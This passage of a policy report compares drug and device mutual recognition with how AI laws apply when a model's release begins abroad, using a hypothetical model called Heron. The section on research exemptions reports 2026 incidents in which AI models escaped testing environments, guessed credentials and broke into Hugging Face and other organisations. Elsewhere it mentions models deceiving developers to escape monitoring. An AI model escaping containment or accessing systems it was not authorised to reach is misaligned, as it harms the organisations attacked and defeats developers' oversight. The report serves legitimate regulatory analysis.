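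Referrals fell from 14.5% of procedures in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. Better applications and clearer guidance probably explain some of the fall, but companies may also have learned which states to avoid.

Referrals were nearly five times as common under mutual recognition as under the decentralised procedure. Ebbers and colleagues think this may be because a state that has already approved a drug is reluctant to change its terms. If so, other countries have more influence when they join a review before the first approval.

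### PIP and the choice of notified body

The EU comes closest to automatic acceptance with medical devices, because a certificate from one notified body is enough for every member state.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants under this system. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid this from the auditors, who announced their visits in advance. More than 400,000 women worldwide received implants with the industrial gel, according to *EU postmarket surveillance plans for medical devices*.

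In 2000, the FDA inspected a Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) plant that made saline implants for the American market and found serious manufacturing faults. *Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse* recounts that the French authorities inspected PIP's factories more often after an abnormal number of implants ruptured, and issued an alert in March 2010. European women might have been better protected if European regulators had acted on the FDA's inspection.

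The PIP case is better evidence that one assessor's mistake can spread widely, when other countries accept its certificate without a check of their own, than that companies choose lenient assessors. There is no good evidence that PIP chose TÜV Rheinland for its leniency, and a stricter auditor might also have missed the fraud.

Stronger evidence of lenient assessors came in 2012, when reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a hip implant and found a notified body willing to certify it. The implant's design resembled one that a manufacturer had already recalled.

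The EU has since made it harder to shop for a lenient notified body. In 2013 it introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help a country check its own notified bodies. It also told notified bodies to visit factories unannounced. *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR)* links the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 to the PIP scandal. The regulation forbids a manufacturer from applying to two bodies at once for the same assessment. If one body refuses a device, or the manufacturer withdraws its application, the manufacturer must tell the next body it approaches.

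### Accepting inspections but not approvals

The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories but not each other's drug approvals. Each side first checked that the other's inspectors worked to an equivalent standard. The FDA checked each EU country separately, accepting inspectors from eight of the 28 in November 2017 and from the last in July 2019. Either side can still inspect a factory itself.

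This agreement gives companies little reason to seek out a lenient country. The FDA can use an Italian inspector's report instead of sending its own inspector to Milan, but the company must still convince the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. The FDA also checked each country's inspectors before recognising their work, so a country with weak inspectors could not join simply because it belonged to the EU.

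### How the UK guards against weak approvals

The UK introduced its International Recognition Procedure in January 2024, after leaving the EU's system. A company that already has approval from an accepted regulator can get a British decision in 60 days, or 110 days for more complicated products. The accepted regulators are those of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland, the United States and the EU, along with the national authorities of EU states, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. A company could therefore choose the most lenient of more than 30 authorities.

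The British regulator, the MHRA, has several protections against this. Under MHRA's *International Recognition Procedure*, last updated in September 2025:

- The MHRA makes its own targeted assessment and can reject the application if the evidence is too weak.
- The company must supply the other regulator's assessment reports. The only parts it may black out are personal details.
- The company must disclose any refusal or withdrawal involving another accepted regulator, with the reasons.
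- The first regulator must have carried out a full review of its own. An approval that itself relied on another country's approval does not count.
- Products that carry more uncertainty, such as gene therapies and drugs of an entirely new type, get the longer review.

The ban on second-hand approvals prevents a chain in which each country assumes that an earlier one reviewed the drug. Singapore, for example, has a quick route for drugs that other regulators have already approved. Without the ban, a company could use an approval from that route to enter Britain.

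New Zealand's planned scheme requires approval from two foreign regulators. In the three-country example, if B accepted only products that both A and C had approved, a dangerous tool would enter B 6% of the time, assuming the regulators made mistakes independently. The true figure would probably be higher, because both regulators would study the same evidence. Skerritt and colleagues, who include employees of the drug company Eli Lilly, object that a two-approval rule will speed up access less. In the example, too, B would have to wait ten months for A.

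Reliance works less well when a regulator has the right to refuse but lacks the staff to use it. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 13 of 20 drug regulators accept foreign approvals directly or shorten their own review because of them. *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products* warns that without good original evidence, attention to local conditions and a strong local team, reliance can lead to "indiscriminate approval of products with unknown benefit". *Trust Beyond Borders* questions how independent regulators in poorer countries can be when a lack of resources pushes them to rely on those in richer countries.

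### Reviewing a product together

Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, lets regulators in several countries review a cancer drug at around the same time. Its other full members are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. The regulators share their analyses and questions, but each makes its own decision, so a company can't use a lenient member's approval to enter the other markets.

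By September 2024 the FDA had approved 101 drugs or new uses of drugs through Orbis, and at least one other member had approved 88 of them. Skerritt and colleagues report that the delay between a company's American and Australian applications was 395 days shorter for Orbis drugs than for other cancer drugs. The delay was 165 days shorter for Canada and 233 days shorter for Switzerland.

Another group, the Access Consortium, includes Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK. Its members divide up the parts of an application, check each other's work and then decide separately. For drugs reviewed this way, companies typically applied to members 68 to 93 days after applying to the FDA, compared with 330 to 467 days for other drugs.

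Some of these differences may arise from how companies and regulators choose drugs for the schemes. Orbis, for instance, takes only drugs that qualify for the FDA's priority review, and companies may be keener to launch those everywhere. But shared review can shorten the wait between countries without requiring any of them to accept a weaker approval.

The most common form of Orbis offers less protection than the name suggests. In that form, a company usually applies to the partner country after the FDA has approved the drug, and the partner doesn't take part in the joint review meetings. The partner gets the FDA's information but can't influence the first decision.

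### Is there any AI approval to recognise?

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows a testing body outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the same or equivalent requirements. That body would test AI systems against European rules, so a developer could not use it to enter the EU market on the approval of a country with weaker review. The developer might still look for the most lenient body available, as device makers could.

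The provision is only useful for products that need outside assessment, which include some high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared nine American, European and voluntary frameworks for the most capable models. All nine call for developers to write and publish a safety plan, and to assess and reduce a model's risks. They differ on whether an outside body must evaluate the model. Illinois requires this, but lawmakers in California and New York removed the requirement from their bills before passing them.

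This agreement could still make launch order less important. A developer that has written a safety plan for California can reuse much of it for the EU, so it has less to gain by delaying the European launch. It would have some work left to do, since the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of risk than any American state's.

Governments cooperate more on tests. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten government institutes set up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice in evaluating AI.

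The institutes have also tested models together, partly to find out whether different teams get the same results. Their first joint exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1. Consistent results matter for any future recognition, because a country can't sensibly accept a foreign test if its own experts would reach a different result when testing the same model.

But sharing a test result differs from recognising an approval. Suppose the British institute finds that a new model is very good at planning cyberattacks. The institute in Singapore can read the result and repeat the test, but Singapore's government has not promised to act on it. A reassuring result from London would not give the developer a right to sell in Singapore either. No institute in the network, weak or strong, can therefore decide whether a dangerous model is allowed into another country.

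American participation in such tests is voluntary. According to CSIS, the government's testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

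Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose to deal with unequal standards by checking the regulators themselves. Their scheme would work as follows:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for the most capable AI models.
2. An International AI Organization checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. It certifies countries, not companies or products.
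3. Certified countries ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified ones.
4. They also refuse to export advanced chips, models and other AI products to uncertified countries.
5. After a transition period, a country must have these trade bans in its own law to keep its certificate.

Each country's regulator would license large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. A country without enough experts could ask the organisation to monitor companies for it, but its own government would still impose any penalties.

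Under international agreements, each government would often prefer that others bear the cost of punishing an offender. The fifth step is meant to solve this problem by making trade with an uncertified country stop by default, so that governments would have to act to avoid enforcement.

The model comes largely from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well countries supervise their airlines. If a country falls below the agency's standards, the American aviation authority can ban that country's airlines from the United States. Trager and colleagues point out that accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must account for much of that improvement, so the figures don't show how much the audits contributed.

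Trager and colleagues also cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. The share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They acknowledge that it is much harder to tell whether money laundering fell.

The export ban would matter more than the import ban to a developer choosing where to launch. The import ban would require the AI behind a product to have been trained in a certified country. A developer could therefore train a model in Britain and still release it first in an uncertified country with no safety review. The export ban would prevent this if it covered access to finished models as well as chips.

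The scheme would also leave differences above the minimum, so a developer could still launch first in whichever certified country had the faster review.

### Objections to certification

Aviation authorities can stop an aircraft at an airport, but anyone with an internet connection may be able to use a foreign chatbot. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. Enforcement would probably work best against large companies with offices and paying customers in certified countries, and worst against models that people can download.

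Powerful countries also have conflicting interests in AI, and some might use the organisation to learn the secrets of their rivals' leading companies. To limit this risk, the proposal leaves inspections of companies to their home governments. But the government most able to inspect a leading developer may also be the one that most wants it to succeed. The organisation would still need to know something about the newest techniques to write useful standards, and Trager and colleagues expect governments to withhold some of that knowledge.

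The strongest form of the scheme could also collapse quickly, because if a few large markets left, others would have less reason to stay. A trade ban might also have to pass a "necessity test" at the World Trade Organization, which depends partly on whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the same goal. Trager and colleagues think a ban based on agreed international standards would probably pass if it reduced the risks.

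Certifying whole countries also ignores differences between developers. A careful developer would lose its foreign customers if its government failed to qualify, while a careless one could keep exporting from a certified country until the regulator noticed. People in uncertified countries might lose access to useful products too.

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit, but three years later the organisation does not exist.

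### The Paris Call

In November 2026 a group of governments and AI companies made a more modest agreement, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most capable models. According to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they will publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and build a public collection of them. Developers also promised to disclose known risks, support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and maintain ways of shutting down models under their control.

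The Dutch government lists nine countries, including France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as signatories of the declaration. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies. The lists may differ because the declaration remains open to new signatories (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*). The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak, and it contains no shared limits on risk.

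It also does not commit any country to accept another's approval. Companies promise to follow standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so the standards can still differ between countries. But the common format could make it easier to detect when a developer chooses its release order to avoid stricter review. If an evaluator in one country published a model's failures and the developer then launched it first in another, outsiders could compare the release with the findings. They could not do this if the developer or a government withheld the findings as sensitive, which is most likely for the most dangerous capabilities.

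## Which AI laws apply to a release that begins abroad?

No country has promised to act on another's review of an AI model, so each applies its own law. Some laws take effect when a company offers a product in a market, while others bind the developer from the start of training, wherever it later sells. The difference matters little when a company launches everywhere on the same day, but when a release begins in one country, the first users can be unprotected.

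In a hypothetical case, a San Francisco company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a model called Heron with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and lets its staff use it for four months. The company then offers Heron as a chatbot in a country with no AI law. Six months later it launches Heron in the EU, and afterwards it tries to launch it in China.

### Training

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the company even before it finishes Heron. The law covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A covered developer with revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident, such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause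 over $1 billion in damage.

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that developing a model also triggers an Illinois law. But in both states, the main disclosure duties begin when the company deploys the model.

The company may also have to notify the EU during training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU. Heron uses 30 times that amount. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. But the FAQ says this duty applies to models that a company is going to place on the EU market, so a company that had not yet decided whether to enter the EU could argue that it had nothing to report.

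### Use by the company's own staff

A company can have a model for a long time before anyone else uses it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. California's SB 53 explicitly covers this period. The company's plan must address catastrophic risks from internal use, and the company must send summaries of its assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

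European law is less clear. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act covers a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". The Act could therefore cover the San Francisco company if it has engineers in Dublin who write code with Heron. Under a recital (an explanatory passage at the front of the Act), a general-purpose model also counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

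But the Act may not cover internal use. Its scope mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market, and its definition excludes models used for research before then. Under the Commission's FAQ, internal use counts if the company needs it to provide a product to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house falls outside the Act. The FAQ is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

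The company could avoid most of this uncertainty by not giving its European staff access to Heron. Even then, Pistillo thinks the Act might apply if engineers in California used Heron for research and colleagues in Dublin worked with the results.

### The first public release

California's SB 53 still applies when the company launches Heron in a country with no AI law. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, without specifying where that party is. The company must therefore publish a report on Heron by the day of the foreign launch, covering its intended uses, its restrictions and the results of the company's risk assessments. The report must give the release date but need not name the country.

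The company must also tell California about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A company making $4 million a month in profit from a market would earn that in about a week, so the penalty alone would not deter a company with a strong reason to launch early.

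The law also does not cover most of the harm that a chatbot is likely to do. Suppose two people in the first country die after following Heron's advice about their medicines. The company would not have to report the deaths to California, because critical safety incidents are more unusual events, such as a death after the developer loses control of the model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The first country has no AI regulator to report them to.

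New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. It would probably not cover Heron until the company offered the model there. After that, the company would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

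### What Washington could do before a foreign launch

The federal government has a voluntary scheme and a much stronger power. Under the voluntary scheme, the June 2026 executive order invites developers to give officials up to 30 days' early access to a model. The invitation depends on the model's cyber capabilities, so it makes as much sense before a foreign launch as before an American one. If Heron were unusually good at hacking, officials could spend those 30 days looking for dangers to American computer systems.

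A company launching abroad could ignore the invitation without penalty, or accept it and still launch if the tests went badly. The government would also be testing mainly for threats to national security, so it would have little reason to check whether the chatbot gave safe medical advice in the first country's language.

Export controls are the stronger power, because they let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company supplies certain technology to foreigners. They led to the withdrawal of Mythos and Fable, and they are the only American measure discussed here that could stop Heron's first launch abroad. But the government uses them to protect American security, so it might block a model that could help a foreign army while allowing one that gave foreign patients bad advice.

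### When European law reaches a launch outside Europe

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are headquartered. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. The Commission's FAQ lists downloads, cloud services and integration into an app as examples. If the San Francisco company offers Heron only in the first country and turns away European customers, it has not placed the model on the EU market.

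Article 2 also covers AI systems run from outside the EU if people use the output inside it. A recruitment firm in the first country that used Heron to rank applicants for a job in Vienna would come under the Act even if it had no office in Europe. A recital limits this rule to output that the operator intends for use in the EU, so the Act probably wouldn't apply just because a tourist emailed one of Heron's answers to a friend in Paris. The rule refers to AI systems but not general-purpose models, and the duties under it depend on what the system does. Many of the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment do not start until December 2027.

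Heron could also enter the EU through a customer. A software company in the first country might build Heron into an accounting app and sell the app in Germany. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the model's original developer then remains responsible for the model duties unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. A developer that wants to release abroad first without triggering EU law therefore has a reason to put that exclusion in its licence.

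These rules protect people in the EU, but they don't give the European Commission authority over what Heron does to users in the first country.

### Release in the EU

Six months later, the company opens Heron to Europeans. The AI Act does not require approval, so it can launch as soon as it has met its duties. It must appoint a representative in the EU, prepare technical documents, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Because Heron counts as a model with systemic risk, the company must also:

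- test the model, including by having people attack it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on from theft and misuse.

Other European laws apply too, including the data protection rules behind many earlier delays.

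Most large developers follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. One measure in the code, quoted by Pistillo, requires a report on how the model "has been used and is expected to be used". That report would cover Heron's six months in the first country, but the AI Office would receive it only after users there had been exposed to the early risk. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, can show compliance in other ways.

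Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An earlier launch outside the EU does not qualify a model for this extra time, so a model released in India in 2024 but in the EU only in 2026 has to comply from its first day on the EU market.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also evaluate a model itself or have independent experts do it (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). If an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can ask the company to reduce that risk. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*). The AI Office may first open a formal dialogue with the company.

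The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Heron's developer, 3% would be $60 million. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with turnover below €500 million, so a small developer could in theory be fined more than its annual sales.

These powers make it riskier to bring a dangerous model to Europe, but they give a developer little reason to launch elsewhere first. An honest company can prepare its documents while it trains the model, so it loses time only if European rules require tests or fixes that it would not otherwise have done.

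### Does the research exemption cover tests that go wrong?

The EU's first attempt to use its new powers concerns events before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September Google reported that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a security test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise (Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

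The Commission's inquiries have become steadily more specific:

- August: it confirms that it has sent requests for information about systemic risk. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30.
- October: the AI Office finds the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic handed over voluntarily insufficient and sends both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.
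- November: it asks both companies how many incidents there were, where the EU was affected and what they have changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it also wants to know whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.
- 4 December: Bloomberg reports that formal investigations could open within the month.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the decision may slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

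The companies' best defence is the Act's two exemptions for research. The first covers models and systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. The second covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents under inquiry happened during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Act applies to them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the inquiry as a test of whether the law covers models that escape.

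One possible answer for the Commission is that the exemption for earlier testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and these models reached real companies' computers. This argument looks weak, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the break-ins.

A better argument rests on the models that OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe, for which they must assess systemic risks that arise during development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would still have to connect the escaped models to ones on the EU market. That may be difficult in OpenAI's case because, according to its technical report, quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

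The wording implies that other models took part. If one of them was on the EU market, OpenAI's reporting duties would cover the incident. An incident involving only unreleased models might go unreported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Commission could also argue that the companies had put the models into service because staff were already using them in their work. The case would then depend on what counts as scientific research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats small experiments under controlled conditions more leniently than research aimed at a product or a production process. By analogy, a model trained to study how deception arises would be exempt, but one that helps engineers build the next commercial model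 would not. He admits that the analogy is imperfect, because pure science can be done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a finding from basic research may end up in a product a year later.

Whatever the courts decide, outside supervision might have helped before release. Huxiu cites an investigation by safety experts which found that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communications in May, two months before the company disclosed the breach, and let training continue.

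If the company launched Heron abroad first and called that launch a research trial, the research exemption would make little difference, because the AI Act would not apply to a chatbot offered only outside the EU. If the Commission won, its authority would cover earlier laboratory work, but not the public release in the first country.

### Release in China

Of these markets, only China would require Heron to get something close to approval. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as a general chatbot could, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

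Officials can ask for changes and test the service before they accept a filing. A technical standard for these assessments requires developers to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. Much of the review concerns politics. The measures require services to uphold "core socialist values", and the standard covers those values as well as discrimination, privacy and unreliable answers.

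The measures do not apply to companies that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so Heron's earlier launches in the first country and the EU would not have broken them. If the company served Chinese users from abroad without filing, the regulator could have the service blocked. Few American developers offer such services there, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot in mainland China.

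Under the same rule, a company in Shanghai could offer a chatbot in Kenya or Brazil without filing it in China. That would be evasive sequencing if the company went abroad because its model gave dangerous medical advice and would have failed the assessment. But if the model would have failed only because it answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, Kenyans would bear no extra risk from using it.

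### How the laws compare

| Law | What triggers it | Is approval needed before release? | Does it cover a first release elsewhere? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | No | No, unless the model also reaches the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with over 10²⁶ operations; some duties start at deployment | No | Yes, mainly for catastrophic risks | $1 million per violation |
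| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developing, deploying or operating a large model in New York | No | Only if the model has a link to New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Advanced cyber capabilities | No, access is voluntary | Yes, if the developer agrees | None |
| US export controls | Supplying controlled technology to foreigners | Yes, where Commerce requires a licence | Yes | Fines and prison |
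| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | In effect, for services that could influence public opinion | No | Suspension or blocking, and penalties under other laws |

The laws with the most demanding safety checks on ordinary products apply only when a company enters the market they govern. The EU and China can examine Heron closely when it arrives, but their laws don't cover its earlier use elsewhere. *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, an article on medical AI, lists offshore deployment among the ways a developer might try to get around the Act.

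California's law can apply to a model released first abroad because it depends on the developer and the size of the model. But it leaves out most everyday harm, and its penalties are small for the companies it covers. It is also easiest to enforce against companies with staff and assets in California. The law does not exempt foreign developers, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Shenzhen that sold nothing in the United States.

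The first country can also pass its own law. Even a short law requiring developers to report deaths and serious injuries would cover the cases of the two users who followed Heron's advice. A small country may hesitate because companies could launch elsewhere instead, and because it may not have the technical staff to enforce the law.

### Reporting the first deployment anywhere

Developers' home countries could close part of this gap by requiring a report on a large model's first deployment, wherever it happens. California would have to change little, because its developers already publish a report when they deploy a new model. Lawmakers could require that report to also include the country of first release, the approximate number of users, whether those users knew they were part of a test, and any safeguards the developer had switched off there.

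Such a report would make it easier to detect when a developer orders its launches to avoid stricter safety review. If Heron's developer disclosed that it had removed a safety filter and had launched first in a small country where it had no staff, journalists and regulators could ask why. If this duty had applied to Microsoft in 2022, the company would have had to state publicly that it was testing its chatbot in India.

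The EU could get similar information by requiring a company, before it places a model with systemic risk on the EU market, to list the model's earlier releases, any serious incidents and, as under Britain's recognition scheme for drugs, any refusal by another regulator. Like the FDA's conditions on foreign trials, this rule would miss a company that abandoned its product after early harm abroad.

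Regulators would also need ways to check the reports. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, points out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The date and country of a launch are easier to check, because users notice when a product appears.

### Sharing incident reports across borders

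A record of the first launch contains little information about what happened afterwards, so regulators also need reports of incidents in other countries. Medical regulators have required such reports for decades. A company that sells a drug in the United States must tell the FDA within 15 days about any serious and unexpected side effect, even if the patient was abroad. European device makers must report certain repairs and recalls outside the EU if they sell the same device inside it.

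AI regulators have less access to each other's information. SB 53 lets California share incident reports with its own agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign regulators. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU only under an agreement that protects its confidentiality. California officials could therefore learn that Heron had escaped its developer's control in the first country, but have no clear authority to warn the Commission or the first country's government.

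European officials want a wider arrangement. Uuk reports that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen is raising the matter in the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents like the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders. The open letter also asks the EU to support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board.

### Objections to reporting and sharing

Unlike a review, a report need not delay the launch, but its cost is a reasonable objection for small companies. Suppose a developer releases 20 new versions a year and spends five working days on each report, at $1,000 a day. The total is $100,000, which is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 10% for one that earns $1 million. A revenue threshold like California's would exempt the small company, but its early users would then lose the protection.

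Incident reports take more work because someone has to read them. A chatbot with millions of users gives bad advice every day, and a rule that required a report each time would make the few that mattered hard to find. A narrow rule can miss incidents that matter, as with the two deaths in the Heron example. Companies might also look less hard for problems if every discovery created a legal duty and evidence for a lawsuit.

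Governments may object that foreign regulators should not supervise launches on their territory. The country where a release begins may have chosen not to regulate AI because it wants the product early, and its officials could resent a rule in California or Brussels that discouraged developers from launching there. This objection is weaker against a duty to report than against a power to forbid the launch. The developer would have to report, but the first country would still decide for itself whether to allow the launch, and would be better informed if it received a copy of the report.

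Sovereignty is a greater obstacle between the large powers. The American government may not want European officials to learn the details of failures at its leading AI companies, especially failures that reveal how well a model can attack computers. According to Uuk's summary, the Financial Times reported in November that Brussels had so far failed to persuade President Trump to support global rules, but hoped the Democrats' midterm victory would make agreement easier. China would have similar reasons to keep its companies' failures secret.

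Governments could begin by sharing less sensitive facts, such as the date and place of the first release, the number of people hurt and whether the developer has withdrawn the model. These facts would not reveal how to reproduce an attack, but a regulator could use them to decide which questions to ask before the model entered its own market.

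## What besides law keeps developers from releasing a riskier model in one region?

Laws in strict markets mostly don't protect the first users of a model launched abroad, but a developer may still have reasons not to give those users a riskier model. A separate version may cost too much, or the model may spread beyond the country where it launched. The company's own rules may forbid the release, and an accident may damage its business in other countries.

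### One version for every market

The Brussels effect, in which companies adopt a strict market's standard worldwide, depends largely on whether separate versions would cost more. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) sets out when the effect should hold for AI.

In their account, a company first decides whether to stay in the strict market. They estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world market for AI, which is a lot to give up. If the company stays, it then decides whether to sell the compliant version elsewhere too. A looser version might earn more abroad and cost less to run, but the company would have to build and maintain two products.

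Suppose a company could earn an extra $6 million a year outside the EU by selling a chatbot that refuses fewer requests. If that chatbot requires a separate $50 million training run, the company will sell the EU version everywhere. If it only requires switching off a filter, at a cost of $200,000, the company has a reason to sell two versions.

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "fork" for the point where a product splits into two versions. An early fork, such as training on different data, is expensive because the company loses the savings of building one model for everyone. A late fork can be very cheap. After the EU revised its rules on driver assistance in 2018, for example, Tesla used a software update to restrict Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Telling the two groups of customers apart is also cheap, since a company can usually check a user's internet address.

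Applied to common safety measures for a chatbot, this reasoning gives the following results:

| Safety measure | What a looser regional version would require | Is the measure likely to apply worldwide? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | A new training run | Yes |
| Testing the model for dangerous skills | Nothing, but the company has already paid for the test | Yes, if the same model is sold everywhere |
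| Blocking dangerous questions with a filter | A change of settings | Not necessarily |
| Telling users that they are talking to an AI | A change to the screen | Not necessarily |
| Having people review conversations | Fewer staff | Less likely, because each extra country adds to the cost |

The last row matters for small countries with their own languages. In 2021 Facebook reportedly employed between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected such numbers to grow almost in proportion to the number of users. A company could carefully train one model for the whole world and still monitor it much less in Amharic than in German.

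They considered a Brussels effect likely for parts of the AI Act, especially for medical devices and some systems that manage workers. They expected less of it in credit scoring and government services, where suppliers tend to be regional. They also warned that some companies, particularly smaller ones, might launch in other markets first and pay for EU compliance later. So even if the effect leads a company to sell the same product everywhere, the product may still reach the EU later than other markets.

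Events since 2022 have partly supported the prediction. The large American developers have stayed in the EU, and GovAI's figures show that about nine in ten of their releases arrived there on time. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices fit both California's law and the EU's code of practice. But the framework overlaps with safety rules the company had already written for itself, so European law may have changed the company's documentation more than its models.

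Similar doubts apply to Anthropic. In a September 2026 post, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that EU law had required much of what Amodei described since August 2025, but that he never mentioned Europe. The law may have influenced him, but the post doesn't show that it did.

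Other cases go against the prediction. Meta wrote an EU exclusion into its Llama licences, and Apple withheld Siri AI from European iPhones, so neither company applied the European standard worldwide. Anthropic gave Fable 5 and Mythos 5 different safeguards depending on how much it trusted the customer, and a less careful company could use the same technique to vary safeguards by country.

### Models that cross borders

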